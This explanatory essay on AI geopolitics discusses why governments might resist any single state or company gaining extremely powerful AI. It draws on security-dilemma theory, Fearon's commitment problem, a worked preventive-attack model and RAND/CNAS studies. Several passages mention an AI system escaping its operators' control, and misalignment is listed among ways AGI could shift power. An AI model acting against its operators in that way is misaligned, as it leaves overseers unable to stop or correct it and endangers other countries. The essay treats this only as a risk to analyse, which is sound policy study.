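# Why governments may resist any single actor gaining extremely powerful AI, and how national incentives shape that resistance

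## Who could get far ahead in AI, and why other governments would care

Very powerful artificial intelligence (AI) could give whoever controls it a large advantage in war, espionage and the economy. A government may therefore resist any other actor that looks likely to control such AI alone. That actor might be a foreign state or a private company, including one from the government's own country. As of late 2026, nobody is in that position. Several companies in two countries build the best systems, and the debate is about what those systems may become.

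Two terms describe the possible next stages of AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all of the mental work that people do, at or above human level. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national-security publication, defines it as the ability to replace human cognitive labour. For example, one system could keep a company's accounts, write its software and draft its contracts as well as its staff do. Superintelligence is AI vastly better than humans at nearly all mental tasks. This definition comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper by Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher; Schmidt, a former head of Google; and Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. One of the paper's examples of what such a system might achieve is a "transparent ocean", in which a navy could locate the nuclear submarines that its rivals depend on keeping hidden.

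Whether anyone will build superintelligence is uncertain. Segal's essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, *The AI Balance of Power*, notes that many leaders of AI companies expect performance to keep rising predictably with more data and computing power. If they are right, superintelligence could arrive within three to five years, though other researchers are more sceptical. Defence ministries routinely plan for events they think unlikely, so they can start to worry about superintelligence before that dispute is settled.

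### The developers at the front

A frontier developer is a company or state project that builds the most capable AI models of its time. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, is one. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, its Claude Fable 5.2 led all public models in late November 2026 with 65 points on the Intelligence Index, which the firm Artificial Analysis compiles from many tests. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from Moonshot AI, had 47. OpenAI, Google and Meta, all American, ranked between the two. Elon Musk's xAI, which makes the Grok models, is another American frontier developer.

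Among Chinese companies, Tom's Hardware names Moonshot, Zhipu, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Xiaomi. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* adds the technology giants Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Most of these companies release open-weight models, which anyone with enough compute can run because the trained parameters are public. The American lead over them has averaged seven months since 2023, according to the research group Epoch AI.

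Compute means the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run their models, including Nvidia processors and the Huawei Ascend chips to which DeepSeek is trying to move its work. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an estimate that the top American developers have roughly 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, even after counting what Chinese companies rent abroad. Hendrycks and colleagues expect chips to become a measure of national power, because a country with more chips could run more AI workers, much as a larger population once supplied more labour.

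### A state or a company

Every developer on these lists is a company. In the 1940s the US government ran the Manhattan Project itself and spent 0.4% of national output on it. Hendrycks and colleagues count several corporate-funded "AI Manhattan Projects" already under way. According to Segal, the US federal government put about $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, while private US investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024. The people who understand the newest models best also work for the companies, so a government may learn late that a model has acquired a dangerous ability.

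The single actor could be a state or a company, and a company's relationship with its government can take different forms. A company can be its government's instrument. Over the last decade, for example, Beijing has developed a plan of "military-civil fusion" to speed technologies with both civilian and military uses, including AI, to the People's Liberation Army. A company can also be a supplier that sells to the state and argues over the terms, or a rival whose decisions compete with the government's.

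One company can play more than one of these parts at once. Segal recounts that in late 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk while American forces were using Claude to support operations in Iran. To Segal, the designation appeared to be an attempt to punish Anthropic and intimidate other technology firms. In this episode, the government depended on a company but could not simply give it orders.

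Companies and states are even harder to tell apart from abroad. Segal points out that large technology firms could cut weaker countries off from models or compute in a dispute over taxes or content rules. A ministry in Brussels or Delhi that relies on an American model cannot easily know whether the company or the US government would be behind such a decision, and the difference may not matter much for its planning.

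### Why governments watch relative power

Unlike a threatened citizen, a threatened government has no police to call. No authority above states can enforce agreements between them, a condition political scientists call anarchy. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) explains that, under anarchy, restraint that would benefit all states if they all practised it may be disastrous for a state that practises it alone. Under these conditions, a country whose AI becomes twice as useful may still be in a weaker position if a hostile neighbour's becomes ten times as useful.

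American policy already compares the country's AI with that of its rivals. The White House titled its AI plan "Winning the Race", and the plan directs the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, to evaluate the leading Chinese models, the capabilities of "U.S. and adversary AI systems", and the state of international competition. After Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, tested the model's skill at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that it was well below the newest American systems. Governments have reason to run such tests themselves, because DeepSeek's own figures put its V4 model closer to the American frontier than the tests of CAISI (2026) did.

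States that only want to be left alone can still end up arming. Jervis explains this with Rousseau's story of a stag hunt. The hunters catch the stag only if they all stay at their posts, and they would all rather eat stag than rabbit. But a hunter who suspects that a companion will run after a rabbit had better chase one too, or he will eat nothing. Voicing the suspicion makes matters worse, because it gives the others grounds to doubt him. If the stag stands for mutual disarmament, the same suspicion leads to an arms race that none of the participants preferred.

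Jervis adds the security dilemma, which the hunters do not face. Many of the steps that make one state safer make other states less safe. Bars on a householder's windows alarm only burglars, but the navy that Britain needed before the First World War to keep its shipping lanes open could also raid any coast and cut off any rival's colonies. When Germany began to build a powerful fleet, the British Foreign Secretary told the King that German naval superiority would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British victory at sea could bring Britain closer to Berlin. Jervis judges this half correct. Germany did build its fleet against Britain, but the British overlooked that German trade and colonies had long been vulnerable to the British navy.

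AI that finds flaws in software can also serve both defence and attack. A government can use it to repair the systems that run its hospitals and power grid, but the flaws it finds may also let it break into another country's systems. The abstract of *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* says the dilemma is weaker when defence is easier than attack and when defensive preparations look different from offensive ones. Whether AI makes defence or attack easier is unsettled. The second condition seems largely absent, because a data centre that trains a commercial chatbot may look the same from outside as one that trains a cyberweapon, and the same building may even do both.

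Jervis argues that the severity of the dilemma depends mostly on what a state could lose if it shows restraint and a rival does not. Large countries can usually survive a mistake. In the American debate over the hydrogen bomb, opponents of a crash programme held that the United States had enough margin to be safe even if the Soviet Union pulled ahead for a while. Supporters thought that a Soviet lead would make catastrophe nearly certain. Much of the disagreement about AI is similar. The article in The Cipher Brief holds that no single threshold in AI confers a decisive advantage, and a government that believes this can be patient. Another government might expect the winner to gain a strategic monopoly, a position in which one actor's AI gives it power that no rival can resist, even one with nuclear weapons. If that government showed restraint, its sovereignty would depend on the rival's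 good behaviour.

Officials act on the danger they perceive, which may differ from the actual danger. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would have to be before it could safely slow down. Nobody had a clear answer, and American policy implied that a larger lead was always better. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, says he wants the democracies' lead to be "as large as possible" to give them room to slow development. This defensive reason may well be sincere, but an official in Beijing has no way to verify it and sees a rival that wants a growing advantage and has named no point at which it would stop.

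### Acting before a rival is strong

Fear of a rival's future strength can lead a state to take preventive action, which is force or sabotage used now to stop the rival from becoming stronger later. Pre-emptive action answers an attack that the state believes is imminent. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. That would have been preventive, because China did not yet have a bomb. A strike on bombers already fuelled for a raid would have been pre-emptive.

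Most of the AI scenarios people discuss are preventive. A state that sabotaged a data centre to stop a rival from training a superintelligent system would be acting on a forecast of what the system could do and how the rival would use it. Either part of that forecast could be wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues still expect some leaders to consider such attacks, and they base a deterrence scheme, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), on the threat of sabotage.

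### Three things a government may fear

The most familiar fear is of being dominated by a rival. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two degrees of dominance. A state with what they call subnuclear dominance could overpower others, for example with a cyberweapon that wrecks their infrastructure, but those states' nuclear weapons would still protect them from the worst. A strategic monopoly would remove that protection too. They compare the sole possessor of superintelligence to the Spanish conquerors facing the Aztecs, because they expect such a system to speed up every later military invention. The comparison shows how large the fear is, but it isn't evidence that AI would work this way.

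A government may also fear an accidental loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop or correct it. If this happened in one country, the harm might spread to others, whose governments would have had no say in the precautions. This fear applies to an ally's project as well as a rival's, and it gives a government grounds to object whether it expects the builders to succeed or fail.

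The last fear is that a domestic company will grow strong enough to rival the state. Segal argues that companies with superintelligence could use cyberattacks, political influence or new weapons to seize power. Without going nearly that far, a company might set technical standards before the legislature does, or withhold a tool that the armed forces have come to need. A government can fear a company even while supporting it against foreign competitors.

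### What "market-oriented" and "authoritarian" mean

How strongly a government feels each fear, and how it responds, may depend on what kind of government it is. A country can combine competitive markets with unelected rulers, because "market" describes how it organises production and "authoritarian" describes how its rulers hold power. The usual contrast between a market-oriented United States and an authoritarian China therefore compares an economic system with a political one.

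The Cipher Brief describes China's AI sector as fiercely competitive, with firms trying to make money in different ways. ByteDance keeps its Doubao model closed and competes for Chinese consumers, while Alibaba gives its Qwen models away to attract customers to its cloud business. MiniMax, a smaller developer, earns roughly 70% of its revenue abroad. CAISI (2025) also found a growing number of Chinese companies at the country's own frontier. 80,000 Hours estimates that China's six leading AI companies together have so far earned only about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. This competition does not give Chinese voters or judges a check on the Communist Party.

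A "market-oriented government" here means one that leaves AI development mainly to private companies and must answer to elections, courts and law. The United States is the main example. An "authoritarian government" means one whose rulers face no competitive elections and no independent courts, and China is the main example. China also relies on private firms to develop AI, so the comparison is mainly about what can restrain the rulers.

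Both labels describe governments, not particular companies, and both simplify. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic shows that a market-oriented government can put heavy pressure on a private firm, and authoritarian governments differ in how much freedom they give businesses. The United States also leads China in AI, so a difference between their policies might come from their politics or from their positions in the race. Middle powers, which have real economic or diplomatic weight but no developer able to match the leaders, can help somewhat in separating these explanations. Segal counts Japan and the Gulf states among them. Both depend on AI built by others, but Japan has elections and independent courts, while the Gulf monarchies do not choose their rulers by competitive election.

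## Why an expected shift in power gives rivals a reason to act early

A government that fears a rival's future strength could negotiate instead of attacking. War kills people and destroys wealth, so some settlement would nearly always leave both sides better off than fighting. Yet wars recur, and in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) asks why two governments that weigh harms and benefits sensibly might still fail to settle. One reason is that each knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other doesn't, and has a motive to bluff. Another is the commitment problem, which is that a state that will soon be stronger can't bind itself not to use its later strength.

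Suppose one country expects to have a superintelligent system in two years and its rival expects to have none. The leading country could offer a treaty that keeps borders and trade terms as they are. The rival might gladly accept if it could count on those terms for twenty years. But once the system works, the leading country could demand better terms, and no authority above states could hold it to the old ones. Even if its leaders are sincere today, they cannot guarantee that their successors will keep the treaty, or that they themselves will once they are much stronger.

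Fearon argues that this missing guarantee, rather than a rival's growth alone, causes preventive war between rational states. If the rising state could bind itself, the two sides could agree on a division today and keep to it, however strong that state became.

The problem gets worse when the thing in dispute is itself a source of power. Whoever holds the Golan Heights, which Israel took from Syria in 1967, has an advantage in the next fight. A state that gives up such ground to avoid a war has less bargaining power in later talks. A demand that a rival halt a large AI training run is similar, because a government that gave in might have less power to refuse the next demand.

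### A condition for attack

A simple model shows when this fear is strong enough to cause an attack. Each year, two states divide a prize worth 1, which represents everything they quarrel over, such as territory, markets and influence. The discount factor d, between 0 and 1, measures how much next year's share counts today. If d = 0.9, one unit next year is worth 0.9 now, and one unit every year forever, starting this year, is worth 1/(1 − d), or 10.

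The declining state would win a war today with probability p, and after the shift in power with a lower probability, p′. War causes it a one-time loss of c, in the same units as the prize, so c = 3 is as bad as losing the whole prize for three years. In the model, the winner keeps the prize for good, so attacking today is worth p/(1 − d) − c.

If the declining state waits, the most it can get this year is the whole prize, which the rising state might hand over to buy peace. From next year the rising state makes the offers, and it offers no more than it must. It has to match what the declining state could still gain by fighting, p′/(1 − d) − c. If fighting would by then be worth less than nothing, it can offer nothing. The declining state therefore attacks if

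p/(1 − d) − c > 1 + d × max(0, p′/(1 − d) − c)

When this holds, no offer the rising state can make today will prevent the war, because even getting everything in dispute for this year would not compensate the declining state for what it expects to lose later.

Suppose a state has a 0.6 chance of winning a war now, victory is worth 10, and next period's payoffs count for 0.9 as much as today's. If war costs 1, attacking now is worth 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5. By waiting, the state can get at most 1 this period plus the discounted value of a later war. If its chance of victory is about to fall to 0.55, a later war would be worth 4.5, so waiting is worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 4.5 = 5.05, and peace just holds. If its chance is about to fall to 0.1, a later war would be worth nothing, so waiting is worth at most 1 and the state attacks. If war costs 6 instead, attacking now is worth 0, so peace holds even if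 the chance of victory is about to fall to 0.1.

Both states would do better under a permanent split than in the war at c = 1. If the declining state received 0.52 a year, the split would be worth 5.2 to it, more than the 5 it expects from attacking. The rising state would keep 0.48 a year, worth 4.8, whereas fighting today would bring it at most 4. But after the fall to 0.1, the rising state could break the agreement and take everything, and the declining state would have no better option than to accept.

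The speed of a shift in power matters as well as its size. Suppose the declining state's chance of victory falls from 0.6 to 0.1 in ten yearly steps of 0.05, again with c = 1. Attacking never beats the best possible offer at any step, so the declining state can end up just as weak without a war. But to prevent an attack, the rising state has to concede 95% of the prize in the first year, 90% in the second, and so on. It can accept this because it expects to take nearly everything later. Few governments are that generous to a rival they are overtaking, so a gradual shift may be less safe in practice than in the model.

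A lower discount factor gives a state less reason to attack early. This may seem backwards, but a leader who thinks only about the next few years has little reason to fight over the balance of power in twenty years. With d = 0.5 and c = 1, attacking now is worth only 0.2, and the state waits whatever it expects.

### How sure a government has to be

In these examples, the declining state knows that the shift is coming, but no government knows that AI will cause such a shift. Suppose instead that the state thinks its chance of winning will fall to 0.1 next year with probability q, and will otherwise stay at 0.6. With c = 1, waiting is worth at most 5.5 − 4.5q. This is less than 5, the value of attacking now, when q is above about 11%.

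| Cost of war (c) | Attacking now | Waiting, if power holds at 0.6 | Waiting, if power falls to 0.1 | Belief in the fall needed for attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5.5 | 1 | about 11% |
| 3 | 3 | 3.7 | 1 | about 26% |
| 5 | 1 | 1.9 | 1 | no belief suffices |

At c = 5, even a state that is certain of the fall gains nothing by attacking. The numbers are invented, and nobody can measure p or c for a conflict over AI, so the percentages are not forecasts. The example shows that a government that expects to lose little by fighting may have reason to attack even if it thinks a rival's breakthrough has only a one in nine chance of happening.

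The last column shows the government's own belief, which may be wrong. Karl Mueller, who has studied preventive war for the American research organisation RAND, makes this point in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). He argues that deterrence depends less on the actual pace of progress towards AGI than on what decision-makers believe about it.

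Chinese leaders' beliefs are hard to establish. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) expects China to follow American AI development closely, and doubts that American projects are secure enough to prevent this. If so, Beijing's estimate should stay fairly accurate. But IAPS also notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that large language models will lead to superintelligence. Their doubt keeps q low for now. If they are wrong, q might jump late, leaving little time to negotiate.

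RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* also points out that uncertainty might make the pressure to act especially strong, or might discourage leaders from taking a great risk against a danger whose size and date are unclear. In the model, the decision depends on which side of the threshold their uncertain belief falls.

This creates a problem for people who advise governments, which Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes as a trap. In *Import AI 430*, Clark (2025) asks whether one should explain to policymakers how powerful AI may become if leaders who are convinced of it are also more likely to attack. He thinks most people would immediately say yes, but he is not fully convinced. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, find a similar difficulty in the case for an American race to superintelligence. That case assumes that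 superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states put their survival first. If both are true, a rival has strong reasons to stop the race by force. An American official who defends the race by saying that superintelligence would be decisive also gives Beijing a reason to raise its estimate of q.

### The RAND framework applied to AGI

Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the fullest treatment of preventive attack in this setting. It assumes that rapid progress towards AGI continues and examines the political consequences. Its framework has four variables: the kind of shift in power a state expects, how well the available preventive strategies would work, what the state would lose by using them, and how inevitable conflict with the rival appears. The first three correspond closely to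 parts of the formula. The fourth concerns the formula's assumption that the stronger state will use its strength.

The published version of their study, which Clark quotes, says an attack is most likely when leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a durable first-mover advantage, meaning a lasting gain that only the first country to reach AGI would get. Clark says the risk falls if AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, because a state that is behind may feel it has time to catch up. An AI system that could quickly improve its own design and then transform an army within months would be much more dangerous, which is consistent with the arithmetic of the ten small steps.

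Sarah Kreps disagrees about speed, arguing in her chapter of Kreps and colleagues that a faster and more transparent race could be safer because the greatest danger is a long period before AGI in which states cannot tell what their rivals have. She is worried about miscalculation, which is a different cause of war from the commitment problem. Transparency would help prevent false alarms, but it would do little to restrain a government that correctly sees that it is about to lose most of its bargaining power, and might even remove the doubt that was holding it back.

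How effective an attack is depends on its targets. Mueller lists laboratories, chip factories, data centres, power supplies, the models themselves and the people who build them as possible targets. An attacker can look for the weakest, but destroying one may not stop the programme. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. That undermines the assumption that a strike settles the matter. If a strike has only a 20% chance of doing so, attacking is worth 2 − 1 = 1 even at the low cost of c = 1, and the state facing a fall to 0.1 no longer gains by it. The published RAND study recommends making strikes less likely to succeed by building dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres, at least if AGI depends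 on very large amounts of compute.

The risk and expense of an attack depend heavily on the method. A missile strike on a nuclear power could start a general war. Mueller notes that cyberattacks and covert sabotage may take very little investment and may be hard to trace, which weakens the threat of retaliation. Defences that make such an attack likely to fail may not deter it either, since an attacker who risks little can accept poor odds. But these methods are also the least likely to end a rival's programme. War occurs in the model only if a government believes it has an attack that is decisive and whose risk and expense are acceptable, and it's not obvious that one exists against either of the two leading countries. Low-risk, inexpensive sabotage that only delays a rival is easier to imagine, but the model leaves it out.

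The conflict that seems inevitable could be a future war or excessive demands that a stronger rival makes without one. The formula assumes that the rising state will take all it can once it is stronger. Suppose the declining state trusts its rival to leave it a share of 0.45 every year after the shift, whether from principle, habit or an interest in trade. Waiting could then be worth as much as 5.05, and the declining state would hold off even if c = 1 and it expected a fall to 0.1. Hostility between the two governments matters because it lowers the share that either expects to keep.

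Burdette and Demelash conclude from three scenarios that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They also judge a preventive war more likely as an attempt to preserve a monopoly on AGI than as an attempt to prevent one. The later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps both judgements but applies the comparison to preventive attacks, a wider category than war.

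One explanation for this ranking in the model is that a monopolist has a better chance of winning and more to protect. Suppose its chance of winning is 0.9 now but would fall to 0.6 if its rival also got AGI. If c is 3, it attacks once it thinks the rival's success is about 15% likely. A state without AGI, whose chance would fall from 0.6 to 0.1 if its rival got AGI, attacks only at 26%, although its loss would be larger. If c is 5, the monopolist attacks at about 22%, and the weaker state never does. The monopolist would also know from experience what AGI can do, while a state without it has to guess. So the country that other governments fear may also be more likely to attack, which gives them a further reason to object to a monopoly before it exists.

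*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, puts the danger higher. It applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence and finds a significant risk of war before one state develops it. The essay calls this war pre-emptive, but most of its argument rests on the commitment problem, which is a reason for preventive war. Fearon's model can support either a high or a low estimate of the risk. It readily predicts war if superintelligence would leave a rival helpless and a strike could stop its development without heavy losses. RAND's low estimate is more convincing for the present, mainly because both conditions are very doubtful.

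### Why states often tolerate a rival's rise

States often expect to lose power relative to a rival without going to war over it. Britain did not fight the United States to stop it from becoming the larger power. The American government considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but did not go through with it.

The model predicts an attack only if a state faces a steep loss of power, believes the loss is coming, and could win a war that would do little harm compared with what is at stake. Most economic rises take decades, so they rarely cause such a steep loss. Nuclear weapons have made wars between the largest powers so destructive that the harm would far exceed any plausible benefit. They may also limit how much power a declining state loses. In a chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, written thirty years after he presented the model, Fearon argues that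 AGI is unlikely to undo mutual vulnerability to nuclear attack and does not justify preventive strikes or panic.

The model also lets the declining state only attack or wait, but real governments have other options. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, steal or copy what it can, and then put the technology to better use. An attack would destroy the research China hoped to learn from. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control and use an AGI built by a private company. If so, an American company's success would worry them less than a government project's.

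Games provide some evidence on the other side. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes a board game about the AI race in which players act for governments such as those of China and the United States. Players who saw their governments falling behind sometimes used military action to keep the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI". The result shows that people find the case for acting early persuasive when they are put in that position. It is weak evidence about real leaders, because players face no real consequences for starting a war and assume from the start that transformative AI is possible.

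Unlike leaders in the model, real leaders can also delay the decision and learn more. Waiting usually makes sense if an attack will still be possible next month and intelligence may show by then that the rival's project has stalled. The RAND essay on stability adds that there is no obvious threshold at which to attack, and that intelligence on a rival's progress is unlikely to be reliable enough to justify starting a war. A government could therefore have good reasons to wait at every stage of a rival's progress, and realize only afterwards that it had missed its last chance to act.

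## Whether being first would bring lasting dominance

A government can miss its last chance to stop a rival only if the rival's lead would last. Early leads in electricity and most other general-purpose technologies eroded as other countries copied and invested. A government that expects the same of AI can focus on catching up. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) attributes the danger of an all-out race to the opposite belief, that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage.

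The belief that being first would bring lasting dominance depends on four claims: better models would speed up AI research, faster research would widen the lead, the lead would produce weapons or wealth, and these would let one country dominate the others. If any of these claims is false, the leader may still gain a good deal, but not lasting dominance.

### Whether AI research would speed itself up

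Much of AI research is writing code, running experiments and studying the results. A model that did this work well could help build a better model, which would do the work better still. Researchers call the extreme version of this process an intelligence explosion. Forecasts of when AI could do such work differ widely. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. In the same collection, Karl Mueller does not expect AGI before the 2030s.

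Automating AI research would widen the leader's advantage in capability but would not, by itself, lengthen its lead in time. Suppose a follower is four months behind when the leader automates its research, and automation makes progress four times as fast. By the time the follower automates its own research four months later, the leader has made sixteen months' worth of progress at the old pace. Both then move at the new speed, so the follower still reaches every level four months late, but the gap between the two countries' models at any moment is four times what it was. If research keeps speeding up as models improve, that gap keeps growing. A follower with fewer chips would also fall further behind in time, and the leading American developers have many more chips than the Chinese ones.

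*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND study, examines when a lead of this kind would grow and when it would fade. It models two economies that differ in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much hardware they own. The most important parameter is λ, the rate at which a gap in quality changes by itself. If λ is −0.25, imitation halves the gap in a little under three years. If λ is 0.5, a leader whose AI starts out 10% better has AI about three times as good as its rival's after five years, even without the other effects in the model.

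Sytsma sets the upper limit for λ with this calculation:

λ ≈ θ × s × (m − 1) × 1.4

The 1.4 is the current yearly growth rate of AI software efficiency, which doubles about every six months. The factor m is how much automated research would speed up this growth. Sytsma sets it at 4, from a range of three to six that Eth and Davidson estimated in 2025. The share s is how much of software progress affects the overall quality of a country's AI, and θ is the share of the speed-up that the leader keeps after rivals have copied what they can. Sytsma assumes that s is a half and θ is a quarter. The result is 0.53, rounded down to 0.5.

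The answer depends heavily on θ, which nobody has measured for automated research. If rivals could copy nine-tenths of the speed-up instead of three-quarters, the same calculation would give 0.21. The calculation also assumes that only the leader automates its research, but a follower a few months behind would soon do the same unless it lacked the chips.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations across a wide range of assumptions, giving the leader a head start of three months to two years. In about a fifth of the runs, the gap closed. In about half, the leader's income was at least 100 times the follower's within twenty years. Of those runs, 96% had a positive λ, which means that the quality gap was self-reinforcing. In the remaining runs, the leader also pulled away but ended only about 30% richer on average. A longer head start made hundredfold gaps more common but hardly changed how often the gap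 closed.

These shares are not probabilities, because Sytsma drew the assumptions evenly from deliberately wide ranges, and different ranges would have produced different shares. The model also leaves out alliances and assumes that AI can fully replace human workers and that its owners can control it. Its more useful result is that a permanent lead usually came from self-accelerating research. Without such research, a leader in the model could still pull far ahead by spending its extra income on more hardware, but this happened in only 80 of the 2,024 runs that ended with a hundredfold gap.

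Sytsma also simulated what happens if the follower waits until the leader's income is five times its own before restricting the leader's access to chips and ability to expand. The strongest restrictions prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of the runs where research did not accelerate itself, but in only 12% of those where it did. A government that expects an intelligence explosion therefore has more reason to act early than one that expects ordinary competition.

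Physical limits might slow an intelligence explosion. Even if an AI produces ideas quickly, researchers need chips to test them. Sytsma's figures for building a chip factory range from two and a half to six and a half years, and for a data centre from a little over one year to five and a half. Most of the early gains would therefore have to come from existing hardware.

### How far behind the followers are

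Public tests give some idea of how fast followers catch up today. Chinese companies have released increasingly capable open-weight models, while the leading American developers mostly keep theirs closed, so comparing open and closed models also roughly compares the two countries. Epoch AI earlier estimated that the best open-weight models lagged by an average of three months on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Its estimate for the period since January 2026 is four months, or 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Chinese models have trailed American ones by longer, an average of seven months since 2023. These figures are not directly comparable, however, because they cover different periods and only one of the comparisons includes open-weight models from American companies.

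The lag is longer for some skills. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months for hacking, where the best open model was GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. The lag was about seven months on a test of whether models understand photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. The hacking figure matters more to a defence ministry than the general index does. Kimi K3 was also well behind in hacking when Britain and the United States tested it in the summer.

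All these lags may be underestimates. *How far behind are open models*, an essay on LessWrong, compares results on public and private tests and concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also mentions that testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, which could overstate the gap if those companies serve degraded versions.

A lag in months also doesn't show how large the remaining difference is. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) matches each open model with the first closed model that reached the same score. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, 3.4 months after GPT-5.4 had reached that level. But the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, already scored 60, and the 3.4-month lag doesn't measure how long an open model would take to reach that score.

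Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in Kreps and colleagues, expect no substantial gap between the times at which the major powers reach milestones. The figures broadly fit that view. A lead of four to seven months, or even twice that, leaves little time to reshape the international order. However, the figures cover only released models, and a government worried about a sudden breakthrough would want to know about unreleased ones.

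According to *Sharper* (2026), a digest from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), export controls have left China short of compute, and some Chinese developers compensate through "adversarial distillation". They gain unauthorised access to American models and extract their abilities, for example by training their own models on the answers. This doesn't work on a model that outsiders cannot query. If an American company kept its best system for its own research, the lag between released American and Chinese models might stay at a few months while China's lag behind that system grew.

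A rival state could close the gap again by stealing the leader's models. Brundage thinks the frontier companies are far from ready to stop a sophisticated state from doing this. He expects other states to stay close behind the United States by default, limited mainly by the compute they have to run and adapt the models. A country that stole a model would have the leader's AI, but it might be able to run only a fraction as many AI workers as the leader.

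### Turning a lead into power

One country could still reach AGI a year before anyone else. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, asked US senators to imagine a model that could do the work of a million of the best programmers at the touch of a button. His testimony, which drew on a paper he wrote with Joel Predd, describes two ways AGI could upset the military balance.

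One possibility is a "wonder weapon", a new capability that emerges suddenly and gives its first owner a decisive advantage. Mitre's example is a system so good at finding and exploiting flaws in computer networks that a single attack would leave the enemy unable to launch a cyberattack in return. The other is a "systemic shift", in which AI changes what makes armed forces strong. Finding forces might become easier than hiding them, or large numbers of cheap weapons might become more useful than a few precise ones.

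Being first matters a great deal for a wonder weapon but much less for a systemic shift. Mitre notes that, in the history of military innovation, the ability to adopt a technology has mattered more than being first to a breakthrough. Fearon explains why in his chapter of Kreps and colleagues. An AI might produce a brilliant design for a drone swarm, but people would still have to build factories, reorganise units and make thousands of small decisions, and they would disagree about them. He suspects that the largest military gains will go to the country that uses AI to make its defence industry far more efficient, which depends more on its society and government than on its AI.

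Mueller assumes that major economies and armed forces will take more than a few years to adopt AGI widely after it arrives. A lead of a few months would run out long before then. Software is the main exception, because a state can exploit a flaw in an enemy's network the day it finds it. If a short lead is ever decisive, it will probably be in cyberwarfare, where Epoch's figures also show one of the larger gaps.

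Jacob Stokes makes a more general argument about conversion in CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026). AGI would not automatically give either the United States or China geopolitical dominance. The state that had it would need to find valuable tasks that it could do, and do more cheaply than the alternatives, and in some cases this might prove unworkable. Stokes names five mechanisms through which AGI could change the balance of power:

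- economic growth and productive capacity
- influence over the global information environment
- new military capabilities
- large-scale misalignment or loss of control
- downstream political effects

Each of them can raise or lower a country's power. Growth seems the most straightforward benefit, and a much richer country could buy more of almost everything, including influence over poorer ones. But Sytsma explicitly does not claim that even a decisive economic advantage would bring coercive dominance. How much political or military power it would bring depends on institutions, deterrence and governments' choices.

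Fearon thinks it fanciful that an AI could persuade most people of whatever its owner wanted, though such control over information would be an enormous power. He expects AI-made propaganda to leave people more divided and less willing to trust anyone, as social media already has in democratic countries. A leading country's own population would be exposed to the same effect.

Misalignment could hurt the leader most, since whoever builds the most capable system first will often be the first to find out whether they can control it. The political effects might also begin in the leader's own country. CNAS advises the United States to cushion AGI's impact on society to preserve cohesion, which suggests that being first would also have drawbacks. It also advises Washington to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first, a plan that makes sense only if a country that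 comes second can still recover.

### Whether AI could cancel a nuclear deterrent

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish subnuclear dominance, which leaves rivals able to retaliate with nuclear weapons, from a strategic monopoly, which makes that retaliation impossible. Their subnuclear examples include cyberweapons, electromagnetic pulse devices that destroy electronics, and new kinds of drones. To gain a strategic monopoly, the leader might locate every submarine and mobile launcher and destroy them together, or build a missile defence that stopped any missiles that survived an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues present all of these weapons as possibilities.

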